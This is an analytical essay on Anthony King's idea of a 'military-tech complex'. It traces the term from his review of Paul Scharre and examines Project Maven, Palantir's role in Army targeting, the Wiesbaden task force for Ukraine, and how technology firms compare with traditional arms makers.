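# Anthony King's concept of the military-tech complex

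## Anthony King and the origin of the term

The military-tech complex is Anthony King's name for an alliance of defence ministries, armed forces and technology companies, in which the companies supply data, software, computing power and expertise in direct support of military operations. The phrase echoes "military-industrial complex", the alliance of armed forces and arms manufacturers whose influence President Eisenhower warned of in 1961. In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) expects the newer alliance to become as powerful in this century as the older one was in the last. He came to the idea through a narrower argument that armed forces have used artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to process data, not to replace commanders or soldiers.

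### King's career

King is a sociologist who has long studied how soldiers and officers work together. He has degrees from Cambridge and Michigan and a doctorate from Salford, according to his University of Exeter profile. Before he turned to AI, he wrote *The Combat Soldier* (2013), a study of generalship called *Command*, and *Urban Warfare in the Twenty-First Century* (2021). He held the chair of war studies at the University of Warwick until late 2023, when he moved to Exeter to direct its Strategy and Security Institute.

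King also spent more than a decade advising the British Army and the Royal Marines, and in 2009–10 he was one of General Carter's special advisers in Kandahar, according to his author page on Fifteen Eighty Four, the Cambridge University Press blog. These ties help to explain how he reached so many serving officers for his work on AI. They also mean that much of his evidence comes from people with a stake in the programmes they describe.

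King's background leads him to look for the people who build an AI system, feed it data and act on its results. In the preface to *AI, Automation, and War*, he calls AI "a manifestation of collective human expertise". Freedman (2026), reviewing the book for *Foreign Affairs*, contrasts this approach with technological determinism, the view that a technology by its own nature determines how armies and societies change.

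### From Scharre's book to King's

King used the term in print in April 2023 in *AI At War*, a review of *Four Battlegrounds* by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre (King, 2023). Scharre writes about the contest between the United States and China over AI, and says four resources will decide it: data, computing power, talent, and institutions. King interprets "institutions" as technology companies.

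King welcomed *Four Battlegrounds* as a change of mind on Scharre's part. On King's reading, Scharre had argued in the earlier *Army of None* that AI would inevitably lead to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. *Four Battlegrounds* dealt with industry, regulation and intelligence instead. The change may be smaller than King suggests, because in the sentence he quotes from *Army of None*, Scharre wrote only that machines "may make life and death decisions".

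Scharre also reported that the US Department of Defense was changing its buying rules so that it could work with software firms, and that Project Maven, a programme begun in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, had tried out the new way of contracting. In King's summary, Scharre "describes the rise of a new military-tech complex in the United States". It is unclear from the review whether "military-tech complex" is Scharre's phrase or King's. King puts quotation marks around Scharre's other formulations but not this one, which suggests that King supplied the term for developments Scharre had described.

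Two journal articles followed in 2024. In *Robot Wars* (2024), King criticises scholars who expect swarms of autonomous drones to dominate the battlefield. He argues that they overrate what swarms can do, overlook how much swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that autonomous weapons favour the attacker. King uses the term again at the end of *Digital Targeting* (2024), now capitalised and no longer limited to one country, writing, "We are currently witnessing the rise of a Military-Tech Complex". He adds that it may undermine existing norms and laws of armed conflict, and urges scholars to study this change, which is already happening, rather than speculate about whether machines might take over.

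King credits others who had studied the development before him under different names. His references include Yoram Evron and Richard Bitzinger's 2023 book on "military-civil fusion" and a 2015 article in which Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke wrote of a "data security-assemblage". King contributed the term "military-tech complex" and a focus on the work that civilian technologists do inside military headquarters.

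In August 2025 King used the term as the subtitle of his book *AI, Automation, and War* and as the title of its fourth chapter. The chapter covers the history of Silicon Valley, the role of venture capital, the political turn of technology executives such as Peter Thiel and Eric Schmidt, and the different paths of Britain and Israel. The term began as a reviewer's summary of American procurement reform, but by then it had grown into a thesis about how several Western-aligned states now prepare for war.

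### What armed forces have used AI for

King's thesis starts from how armed forces have used AI over the last decade. According to King, they have used it mainly to handle data at a scale and speed beyond human capacity, in planning, targeting and cyber operations. The typical product is a decision-support system, software that sorts information and proposes options while a person decides. King treats automated weapons as a smaller part of military AI use, though he notes that ships and air-defence batteries have carried them for years and that the US Army has flown a pre-programmed swarm of 97 drones against a designated target.

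King gives two reasons why the proportion should stay as it is, one of which is the way machine learning works. As he explains it, a program processes huge amounts of data and keeps adjusting the weight it gives to each piece until its answers become coherent. The resulting model represents what tends to occur together, but does not represent cause or intention. On a bounded task with plenty of data, such a program beats any human. Outside its data it is brittle, and King goes so far as to write that "even the tiniest change" in the environment makes it useless. A drone hunting soldiers in a city would encounter civilians and fighters mixed together in a constantly changing situation, and he saw no obvious data for training it.

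His other reason is that command takes judgement, because a commander has to interpret many kinds of information and balance military against political considerations. King draws on the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who argue that AI suits simple decisions with perfect data. He also argues that Google and Amazon have more data than anyone, but their managers do not expect an algorithm to set company strategy.

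Better technology can overturn the argument from brittleness, because that argument describes the technology at a particular date. The argument from judgement is about a kind of decision, and it would hold for as long as nobody knew how to tell a machine what a good outcome in war is.

King relies on the recent past for evidence. In *Digital Targeting*, he cites the philosopher David Hume's view that we observe events following one another but never the causal link between them, and concludes that scholars should examine what armies have done with AI before predicting what they will do. He reads American, British and NATO strategy papers and finds that data is central to all of them, then examines practice because it often differs from policy. The article's two cases are the US Army's help with Ukrainian targeting in 2022 and the British Army's part in mass testing for COVID-19 in Liverpool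 in 2020.

In Liverpool, a brigade of about 2,000 soldiers had to decide where to put test sites for people without symptoms. Its mapping cell, a captain and a staff sergeant, combined health records with data on population density and virus levels in waste water. They found that the brigade's first sites had favoured better-off districts, so it shifted its effort towards poorer and more crowded ones, using gyms and community centres that residents already knew. King treats the virus as a stand-in for an insurgent hiding in a city because the brigade's commander had thought of it that way.

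*AI, Automation, and War* adds evidence from the campaign against the Islamic State group, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and interviews in the United States, Britain and Israel. In the acknowledgements, King counts 126 people in armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) gives the number as 123.

King makes a good case that data processing matters, but a weaker case that it matters more than autonomous weapons, because he chose cases that involve data processing and did not look for autonomy with the same care. Liverpool is hardly a case of AI, since King concedes that the brigade "did not routinely employ machine learning programs". His use of Hume also weakens his own prediction that intelligence is likely to remain the main military use of AI. If the past cannot show that drone swarms will come,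 it cannot show that they will stay marginal either.

### The claim against the events of 2026

Kaushik Roy, a military historian at Jadavpur University, notes in StrategyPage's *Book Review* that King is concerned with the present and the next five years, not with what AI might do in 20 to 40 years. Events of 2026 therefore fall well within the period his forecast covers.

King's chapter on the limits of AI in *AI, Automation, and War* describes the models of 2023 to 2025, and AI has changed a good deal since then. The leading models of late 2026 work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tiniest change renders the technology useless. The chapter also uses the driverless car company Waymo as an example of how full automation struggles, but Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver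 in several American cities. Its cars cope with busy streets, which King would have counted as a fluid environment, though a rare situation can still defeat them. Unlike in war, nobody on an ordinary street is trying to deceive the cars or shoot at them.

Programming tasks usually come with some test of whether the work succeeded, but a general deciding whether a strike is worth the political damage has no such test. Progress in software is therefore weak evidence of whether a machine could exercise command judgement well.

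On 6 July 2026 an autonomous Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for *The New York Times* that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. There it chose its exact target without human input, most likely propane tanks, which its software was trained to recognise, but it hit a wall before reaching the target.

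Ukrainian investigators told Kramer that the drones used in the city had no antennas and that each carried a small commercial computer made by the American chip company Nvidia. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the investigators could inspect the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the code that showed what it was programmed to find. The account depends heavily on these Ukrainian sources. Meduza (2026), in its summary *NYT*, pointed out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article. Reporters did see two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module inside was its own.

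This weakens part of King's reasoning. He could think of no data that would prepare a drone for combat in a town, but a Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that this one had trained in virtual reality, which let its makers generate the data they lacked. However, finding a propane tank at a petrol station someone else has chosen is the kind of bounded recognition task King expects AI to do well. Telling a fighter from a bystander is much harder. The drone killed three bystanders, though as far as anyone knows it did not aim at them. Such weapons have also not become common. According to Meduza, until the summer of 2026 both sides used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stretch of an attack, after an operator had selected the target.

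An earlier incident raises a difficulty for King's method. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed a battlefield test from two years before. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, instructed to destroy whatever they met, and two Russian soldiers died. If the manufacturer is right, the test took place before King's book was published but became public only afterwards. A scholar who counts only what armies are known to have done will undercount what they prefer to keep secret, which surely includes autonomous killing.

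The other half of King's claim is that AI has not replaced commanders. In a note for the *Journal of Peace Research*, Alnajar challenges this using the book's own account of Israeli targeting in Gaza, where officers had 20 seconds to confirm a target proposed by software. He argues that at that speed, humans only approve what the algorithm has already selected. King answers that deferring to a machine is still a collective human choice. That is true, but because someone always chose to install the machine, this defense makes the claim very hard to refute.

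King's view of where the main problem lies has held up better. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, discusses the Zaporizhzhia deaths alongside AI-assisted bombing in Gaza and Iran, and concludes that the use of AI in decisions about strikes has proved more controversial, and deadlier for civilians, than killer robots. King's claim still describes what armies mostly do with AI in 2026, but it looks much less reliable as a forecast for the rest of his five-year period than it did in 2023.

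### Whether the concept needs the claim

The idea of a military-tech complex does not exclude autonomous weapons. If autonomous weapons do spread, contrary to the forecast, technology companies would still matter because someone has to supply the chips, software and training data. King makes a similar point when he writes that future swarms would rely on data processed by AI. His review of Scharre lists, among the new partnerships, a contract of nearly $100 million for the technology company Anduril to develop an AI-based defence against drones.

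Zaporizhzhia shows that an army can depend on a technology company without being allied to it. Nvidia told Kramer that it does not sell the module in Russia, that the module is made for students, developers and startups, and that resellers offer it widely. It costs a few hundred dollars. Whoever built the drone needed no contract with Nvidia and no Nvidia engineers at headquarters. A reader's notes on *AI, Automation, and War* suggest that King's argument would weaken if states obtained results from AI without close ties to commercial technology firms. Zaporizhzhia comes close to being such a case, but it is only one, and Kramer's report does not establish who trained the software. Training it may well have required a closer partnership than buying the module did.

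King's concept depends on AI needing constant attention, not on the absence of autonomous weapons. King holds that developers do best when they refine an algorithm step by step against a specific problem, and he quotes one of Scharre's interviewees: "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition." When software is brittle, programmers have to work closely with officers to update the model as the enemy changes its habits. If AI became robust enough for a company to deliver it finished and do no further work on it, an army could buy it much as it buys shells, whether or not it was autonomous, and the military-tech complex would begin to resemble the older military-industrial complex.

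## What the military-tech complex is, and how it differs from the military-industrial complex

Microsoft joins what King calls the military-tech complex when its data, software, computing power or staff directly support military operations, for example by helping a headquarters find targets. Selling office software to a defence ministry would only make it a supplier. The firms King names include Microsoft, Anduril, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, and Palantir, which makes software for combining and searching large bodies of data. In *Digital Targeting*, King also lists Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, among the data experts that armed forces often rely on.

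Ministries provide money and contracts and decide who may handle secret material. Armed forces provide the military problem, the officers who understand it and much of the data, such as drone footage. The firms provide the machines, the programs and the people who can turn that data into a list of possible targets.

King uses the word "complex" to mean a change in the institutions themselves, not just a contract between buyer and seller. The new complex, he writes, "reconfigures the armed forces as an institution", and he points to civilian engineers and data scientists who work beside military staff in headquarters, as an ordinary supplier's employees would not. The arrangement can also outlive a particular supplier, as ordinary procurement can. Google did not renew its contract for Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and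 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, continued the work, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026).

### Eisenhower's warning and the two triangles

Eisenhower named the military-industrial complex in his farewell address of 17 January 1961. Before the Second World War, he recalled, the United States had no permanent arms industry, and civilian manufacturers could switch to making weapons when the country needed them. The Cold War had since created an arms industry "of vast proportions" and a defence establishment of three and a half million people. Eisenhower accepted that the country needed both, but he worried about their political power and warned that "we must guard against the acquisition of unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". Such influence can arise without a conspiracy, as "unsought" implies.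 A company that depends on military orders will press for more of them, and officers, politicians and workers often have their own reasons to agree.

In his speech about the military-industrial complex, Eisenhower also warned that public policy could "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He had in mind a state that paid for research and came to depend on the researchers. In King's military-tech complex, many of the experts work for companies with their own money, which makes this less famous warning at least as relevant as the one about the military-industrial complex.

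Political scientists later described the American arrangement as an "iron triangle" of the military, the arms industry and Congress. The military asks for a weapon, Congress pays for it partly because the factories employ voters, and the manufacturers support the campaigns of helpful members. Salisbury (2024), in *Beyond the iron triangle*, finds the triangle inadequate even for the older military-industrial complex, and treats that complex as an "assemblage", a looser collection of people and institutions.

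King's fourth chapter ends with a "digital triangle" of technology firms, armed forces and defence ministries. It leaves out Congress, which was part of the iron triangle, and gives the armed forces and their ministry separate corners instead of a shared one. The split makes sense, because fighting units have sometimes wanted a company's software before the central bureaucracy did. Leaving out the legislature also helps King include Britain and Israel, where legislators have less say over individual weapons than members of Congress do.

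For the United States, though, the digital triangle should also include Congress. Congress wrote the 2016 provision that allows the Pentagon to move a successful prototype directly into production under a flexible agreement, and technology firms clearly think its members are worth persuading. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies with military business had increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, although the largest arms makers still spend far more. There is also a good case for adding investors to the model.

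### King's argument, step by step

Across his review of Scharre, *Digital Targeting* and the book, King builds an argument for why this alliance forms:

1. The military value of AI lies mainly in processing data.
2. Technology firms own most of the computing power, software and talent for doing so.
3. Programmers have to keep refining the software against a particular military problem.
4. The firms therefore stay involved in operations after the sale.
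5. Continued involvement produces a lasting alliance.

King warns that data processing has limits. Israel had one of the most data-rich militaries in the world when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. Its sensors and intelligence networks failed, King notes, although Egypt had sent a warning days before. He adds that biased data can lead to false targets and that an enemy may deliberately corrupt the data. These problems count against the more enthusiastic claims for military AI, but they fit his argument about the firms, because an army would have less need of outside specialists to prepare and check its data if that data were always clean and complete.

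The American case strongly supports the claim about ownership. The US Army corps that helped Ukraine with targeting in 2022 had its own data cell and a civilian chief technology officer, but King found that it lacked the expertise to organise the mass of data or write the algorithms, and relied on Palantir. Roy, reviewing the book in StrategyPage, concludes from it more generally that US forces could neither acquire nor sustain their AI systems without Silicon Valley.

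Armed forces clearly need outside experts in data, but King's other cases suggest that these experts need not work for technology firms. In Liverpool, the British brigade relied on the National Health Service, water companies and university researchers. In Kyiv, the journalist David Ignatius, whom King quotes, saw a targeting system that ran on Palantir's platform but used some AI tools developed by Ukraine.

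Large AI models strengthen the firms' position, because few armies could assemble the computing power and specialised staff they require. US forces have used Claude with Palantir's Maven system to select and rank targets in Iran and Venezuela, according to a former naval intelligence officer writing for Georgia Tech (2026). The former officer argues that this was possible only after decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled personnel, and that some organisations waste advanced technology while others make up for its weaknesses. The firms therefore do not own everything that military AI needs to work, since an army that bought the same model without that preparation would get much less from it.

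Claude's use in targeting also complicates the idea that military software must start from a particular military problem. Anthropic sells Claude to the general public, and the military connected it to Maven. King's point about refinement still applies to that connection, since somebody has to link the model to the right data and test its answers. It applies less well to Claude itself, which improves mostly for reasons unrelated to war.

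AI that writes code could take over some of that remaining work. A headquarters with a few data specialists of its own might have a model write a new map layer or a new filter for drone footage the same day, where it once needed a Palantir engineer. It would then depend on the model's maker, which can change or withdraw the model and set conditions on its use. An army could reduce this dependence by running an openly available model on its own machines, though it would then have to maintain and test the model itself.

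The Pentagon has spread its dependence across several suppliers. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to make their AI available on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If those models can do the same jobs, no single company is indispensable, though the industry as a whole still is. Code-writing AI would therefore probably preserve the alliance while reducing the number of civilian engineers in headquarters. That would be awkward for King's concept, because those engineers are its most distinctive part.

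Military contractors have long stayed involved after a sale, but in the military-tech complex they do a different kind of work. Lockheed Martin supports its F-35 fighter for decades after delivery and controls much of the technical information that maintenance crews need. Repairing an aircraft keeps a weapon ready for use, whereas adjusting targeting software affects which people or buildings an officer sees as targets. Contractors who adjust this software work inside the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Alnajar regards this as the concept's real contribution, an update of Eisenhower's framework for a time when private technology firms "sit inside operational kill chains".

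King moves rather quickly from saying that tech firms are involved with the military to saying that they are allied with it. A firm can service what it has sold without sharing any further interest with its customer. An alliance requires common interests, and there is good evidence of those among executives and investors. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to figures from the data company PitchBook cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Four technology executives, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar, have taken the oath of office in a US Army "Executive Innovation Corps". Maven is now a "program of record", which gives Palantir long-term funding. The alliance looks durable at the top of the firms but much less so below, where many engineers want no part in it. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about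 100 from OpenAI signed a letter in 2026 against letting the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

### How the two complexes compare

In his review of Scharre, King draws the basic contrast between arms manufacturers and technology firms. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman became skilled at delivering tanks, ships and aircraft to the Pentagon's specifications. Technology firms sell data, software and computing power, and "ultimately, they are selling expertise". They often cannot tell in advance what their software will do for an army, so they prefer an open-ended collaboration to a contract for a finished product.

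| | Military-industrial complex | Military-tech complex |
|---|---|---|
| What firms sell | Weapons and vehicles built to a military specification | Data, software, computing power and expertise |
| How the military buys | Long acquisition programmes, in the past often seven to ten years | Short, flexible agreements that grow if the work succeeds |
| Who pays for research | Mostly the government | Mostly firms and their investors, building on earlier government research |
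| Military share of revenue | High: the Pentagon provided 65% of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2024 | Small at Microsoft, large at Palantir, very large at Anduril |
| Where staff work | Mainly factories, shipyards and repair depots | Mainly company offices, with some staff in military headquarters |

The revenue figures fit King's contrast least well. Lockheed Martin reported sales of $71 billion for 2024. The Pentagon accounted for 65 per cent, and most of the rest came from other parts of the US government and from foreign customers, chiefly governments. Microsoft's revenue for the year to June 2024 was $245 billion, and it does not publish the share that came from military customers. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Microsoft shares with Amazon, Google and Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion over several years. Even if Microsoft received all of that in a single year, it would be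 less than 4 per cent of its revenue, though the company has other military business.

Palantir, by contrast, earned 55 per cent of its 2024 revenue of $2.9 billion from government customers. Some of those customers are civilian agencies, so the military share was lower. Its total revenue rose to about $4.5 billion in 2025. Anduril publishes no accounts, but its co-founder Trae Stephens put its 2024 revenue at about $1 billion. Its customers are mainly armed forces and security agencies.

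These numbers affect how much the Pentagon and its suppliers depend on each other. The Pentagon is the only American buyer of missiles and aircraft carriers, and it grew used to setting the terms. In Silicon Valley it is "not even an important minority buyer", as Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, said in a 2021 podcast that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes. Microsoft could lose its military contracts and remain one of the largest companies in the world. Anduril could not survive such a loss in its present form, and Palantir would lose a large part of its business. King's category of technology firms therefore includes companies with very different reasons to please the armed forces. In his review, Freedman identifies global commercial interests as a complication for civil-military relations, and these interests belong mainly to the largest firms.

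### Anduril, old Silicon Valley and China

One company can belong to both complexes, so it makes more sense to sort activities between them than to sort companies. Anduril builds weapons, as Lockheed Martin does, and in 2026 it won new missile contracts from the Pentagon. It also sells Lattice, a system that combines streams of battlefield data. Nimra Javed, reviewing King's book for Australian Outlook, mentions Lattice among his examples of AI in planning. When Anduril's engineers adapt Lattice for a unit in the field, they do the work that defines the military-tech complex. The large arms makers have also moved into the military-tech complex, by investing in defence technology start-ups through their own venture funds.

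Silicon Valley's history is a more serious problem for any claim that the alliance is new. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, had defence contracts to make silicon chips, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA paid for much of the early work on computing and the internet. Freedman notes in a review that military contracts first spurred the digital revolution. In *Digital technologies*, Guarascio and Pianta (2025) likewise study civilian and military development as paths that have interacted throughout.

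Technology executives prefer to say that Silicon Valley and the military separated and then reunited. In Sankar's version, the break began at a 1993 Pentagon dinner, later known as "the Last Supper", where William Perry, then deputy secretary of defence, told arms makers to expect deep cuts. Mergers followed, and within two decades a few large companies dominated the industry. Silicon Valley meanwhile turned to consumers. One reason for caution about this account is that Sankar's company, Palantir, sells the remedy for the separation. The break was also never complete. Lockheed Martin kept its operations in the Valley throughout, and Palantir took about $2 million in early funding from In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies.

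The direction in which technology travelled did change. In the 1950s the military paid for chips that civilians later used. By 2015, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford to appeal for help, much of what the Pentagon wanted was technology that firms had developed for shoppers, advertisers and office workers. That reversal supports King's claim of novelty better than cooperation alone does. But the older public investment still matters. On the Lawfare podcast the historian Susannah Glickman argued that these companies benefit from government-funded research and infrastructure, and that destroying that research and infrastructure makes long-term innovation impossible.

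The new complex has not replaced the old one. The five largest arms makers, Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman, receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations. The nine AI companies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' analysis had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for military work in the last fiscal year, or about 0.6 per cent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. These companies are only a small sample of the AI sector, so the sector's share is larger, but the gap is still very large. In spending, the two complexes are far from the parity that King expects. Power over how an army finds its targets may matter more than a share of the budget, but comparing the two complexes would then depend on influence, which is much harder to measure.

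Others describe the change as a merger. Jacobin writes of Silicon Valley joining with the military-industrial complex. University of Technology Sydney's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) cites the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who warned in 1956 of an elite drawn from big government, big military and big business, and argues that companies like Palantir combine all three. Anduril's missiles and the arms makers' venture funds support this reading, but it is less convincing for Microsoft or Amazon, where military work is a side business. The military-tech complex is best described as an addition to the older complex that overlaps with it.

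China pursues much the same end by different means through military-civil fusion, a state strategy for making civilian industry and research serve the armed forces. In 2017 Xi Jinping set up a party commission, with himself as chairman, to direct it. According to King, Scharre describes how the Communist Party's spending on surveillance helped Chinese AI companies grow and tied them closely to the government. America's largest technology companies, by contrast, are "independent centers of power, often at odds with government". King nevertheless counts Evron and Bitzinger's book among the forerunners of his own work, so he evidently sees a resemblance between military-civil fusion and the military-tech complex.

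The clearest difference between the American and Chinese arrangements is how freely companies can refuse military work. Google could leave Project Maven and suffer little for it, while a Chinese company that refused the Communist Party would run a much greater risk. But others took over Google's work, so one firm's freedom to refuse only modestly limits what the American military can obtain. If Washington began to compel firms to supply AI on terms they had rejected, the American arrangement would move closer to the Chinese one.

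## Project Maven, Palantir and civilians in military headquarters

King treats Project Maven as the model case of the military-tech complex because it changed both how the Pentagon bought software and what the software did. Palantir later took over the programme's most visible part, and American commanders in every region of the world now use the resulting software.

### Maven from 2017 to Google's exit

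By the mid-2010s, American drones were sending back far more video than analysts could watch. In King's example, the Air Force used footage from an aerial surveillance system called Gorgon Stare to trace a car bomb in Kabul back to the attackers' safe houses, but analysing the footage by eye was very slow. The Air Force therefore began trying computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. In April 2017 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence, signed a memo that set up an "Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team", better known as Project Maven, to use computer vision on a larger scale.

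Robert Work declassified drone footage so that companies could train their algorithms on it. He also replaced the usual long acquisition process with 90-day sprints, in which a company had to show that it could help. The Pentagon extended its contract only if it made progress. By July 2017 Maven had a first system that could detect 38 classes of object. By the end of the year special operations forces were using it on video from a small drone called ScanEagle in the fight against the Islamic State group.

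King's account leaves out how badly the early software worked. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the programme, describes its first trials in Somalia. The algorithms marked far too much, and because they judged each video frame separately, the markers around objects flickered on and off. The analysts soon stopped using the algorithms. Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work among the analysts and adjust the tool. One question was whether a marker should be a box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder. Eventually an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, though Manson calls the technology "extremely shonky for years after that".

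The software's problems in Somalia support King's argument better than his own tidy summary does. The software was of little use until someone sat with the analysts and adapted it to their needs. King thinks this kind of work binds firms and armed forces together.

Other parts of Manson's research support King's argument less well. Robert Work told her that the purpose of AI had always been autonomy, both "at rest", in a system that finds targets and matches them with weapons, and "on the move", in robots and drones. Maven's staff also tried early on to put AI aboard drones. King uses Maven to show that armed forces have wanted AI for processing data. Maven delivered that first, but its founders hoped to get more from it.

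Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran Maven day to day, wanted to work with Google more than any other company. He could not interest its research laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, so he turned to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Google worked on detection algorithms and on what Cukor hoped would become, in Manson's phrase, "a kind of Google Earth for war".

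Google began working on Project Maven in 2017, and its staff protested in 2018, though King's review dates the protest to 2017. Maven's defenders said at the time that the project had nothing to do with targeting. Manson concludes that it was intended for targeting from the start, so the protesters were right on that point. Google dropped its objection to weapons work in 2025.

After Google left, Cukor asked Palantir to build the map display. Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyse the data, not just display it. Over six months it developed a pilot in competition with other firms. The pilot became Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence on one digital map. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, where he often spent his Friday evenings. He rejects the charge, and as far as Manson knows, nobody ever upheld it. But she thinks he always expected Palantir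 to win, which suggests that trust between a few individuals mattered at least as much as the new style of contract.

### What became of the buying reforms

King presents three other bodies or schemes as part of the same change. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, has been the most durable of them. It gives companies quick, flexible contracts for prototypes. Drawing on Scharre, King reports that it could offer a contract in 26 days and that it hired 120 companies from outside the traditional defence industry in its first five years. Since 2023 its director has reported directly to the secretary of defence.

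The Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. Its first permanent director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had also directed Maven. The centre wrote software to map wildfires and assess damage after disasters, though King admits that the military value of these examples is unclear.

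King is wrong about the third, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). He wrote in April 2023 that JEDI, "after early difficulties", had reformed the way the Pentagon bought technology, but the Pentagon had cancelled it in July 2021. JEDI was a plan to pay a single company up to $10 billion over ten years for cloud computing. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, but Amazon sued, and the dispute held up the work until the cancellation. In December 2022 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with the cloud contract that Microsoft now shares with its rivals. King's example of JEDI's benefits is the contract for Anduril's defence against drones, but that contract came from the Defense Innovation Unit.

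King first described JEDI as a success, but in his 2025 book he counted the fight over it among the obstacles to military AI. JEDI's failure arguably fits his thesis better than a success would have, because a technology company was strong enough to block one of the Pentagon's most important contracts in court, and the Pentagon then divided the work among the largest bidders.

### Palantir's way into the Army

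Palantir's software first reached the armed forces through their fighting units. King traces the software to Igor, a program PayPal used to detect fraud. Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, helped set up Palantir in 2003 to apply similar methods to national security. The company began selling to American units in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, according to King's *Digital Targeting*. By 2011, more than three dozen special operations and Marine units were using its software, as were several Army units.

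These units already had an official system for combining intelligence, the Army's Distributed Common Ground System, but found Palantir's easier to use and better at sorting large amounts of data. The Army's central bureaucracy disagreed, and over the next three years it turned down requests for Palantir from at least 17 brigades. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army over its buying practices. Special operations forces were useful first customers because they had their own money and unusual freedom to spend it. Palantir also recruited mid-ranking personnel who had used such tools in the field, while older contractors tended to hire retired generals.

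King disputes Thiel's claim that Palantir played an essential part in finding Osama bin Laden, and says its part was small at best. He thinks the software became really effective only in the campaign against the Islamic State group between 2014 and 2018. By then Palantir had written small applications that searched a particular body of data and sent an alert when something important appeared, such as a clue to the location of one of the group's leaders.

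Generals Erik Kurilla and Christopher Donahue, who had both served in special operations, then carried the method into the regular Army. They commanded XVIII Airborne Corps one after the other. The Corps, based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, keeps troops ready to deploy anywhere at 18 hours' notice. King writes that Kurilla used techniques from Maven in Afghanistan as a brigadier general and later told colleagues, "I have seen what it can do. We are never going back". King says Kurilla then brought these techniques to his command of the 82nd Airborne Division, but Kurilla already held that post when Maven began in 2017. Kurilla may have been thinking of earlier data tools, or King may have placed the experience in the wrong period.

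### Who worked at Wiesbaden

In February 2022 the Pentagon sent more than 300 people from the Corps' headquarters to Wiesbaden in Germany under Donahue. Jones (2026) writes in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, that they formed the core of an operation called Task Force Dragon. King (2024) calls it Security Assistance Group-Ukraine, but that was the permanent organisation that replaced the task force late in 2022. Jones relies heavily on a 2025 *New York Times* investigation, as does Evans in *The Spectator*, so their accounts do not independently confirm each other.

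| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Donahue and his staff | Commanded the task force and advised Ukraine on operations |
| American and allied intelligence officers, planners and fire-control staff | Analysed data, ranked targets and reported Russian positions |
| General Mykhailo Zabrodskyi | Acted as the main Ukrainian partner |
| A Polish and a British general | Served as Donahue's deputy and as head of the logistics hub |
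| Jared Summers and the Corps' data cell | Oversaw technology and organised the Corps' data |
| Palantir contractors | Adapted the company's software to the operation |

The task force sent the Ukrainians a target's coordinates and priority over a secure link but did not reveal how it had found the target. Officials avoided the word "target" and spoke of "points of interest" because they did not want Russia to treat the United States as a party to the war.

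Soldiers held most of these posts. King's argument rests on the last two rows of the table, where *Digital Targeting* contains a mistake. King writes that Kurilla made Schuyler Moore the Corps' chief technology officer and that Donahue gave the job to Summers in 2022, but he also quotes Donahue calling Summers "our first Chief Technology Officer". Donahue was right, and the Army's report of Summers's farewell, *XVIII Airborne Corps Honors Outgoing Chief Technology Officer* (Visser, 2023), dates his time in the post to 2021–2023. Moore became the first chief technology officer of Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, as CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Chief Technology Officer* (2022) announced that October. Kurilla had left the Corps to run Central Command earlier that year, so King probably confused Kurilla's two headquarters.

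The corrected version still supports King's thesis, because two major headquarters creating the same civilian post within about a year is better evidence of a trend than two people holding one job. Andrew Moore, who had led AI work at Google Cloud, also became an adviser to CENTCOM.

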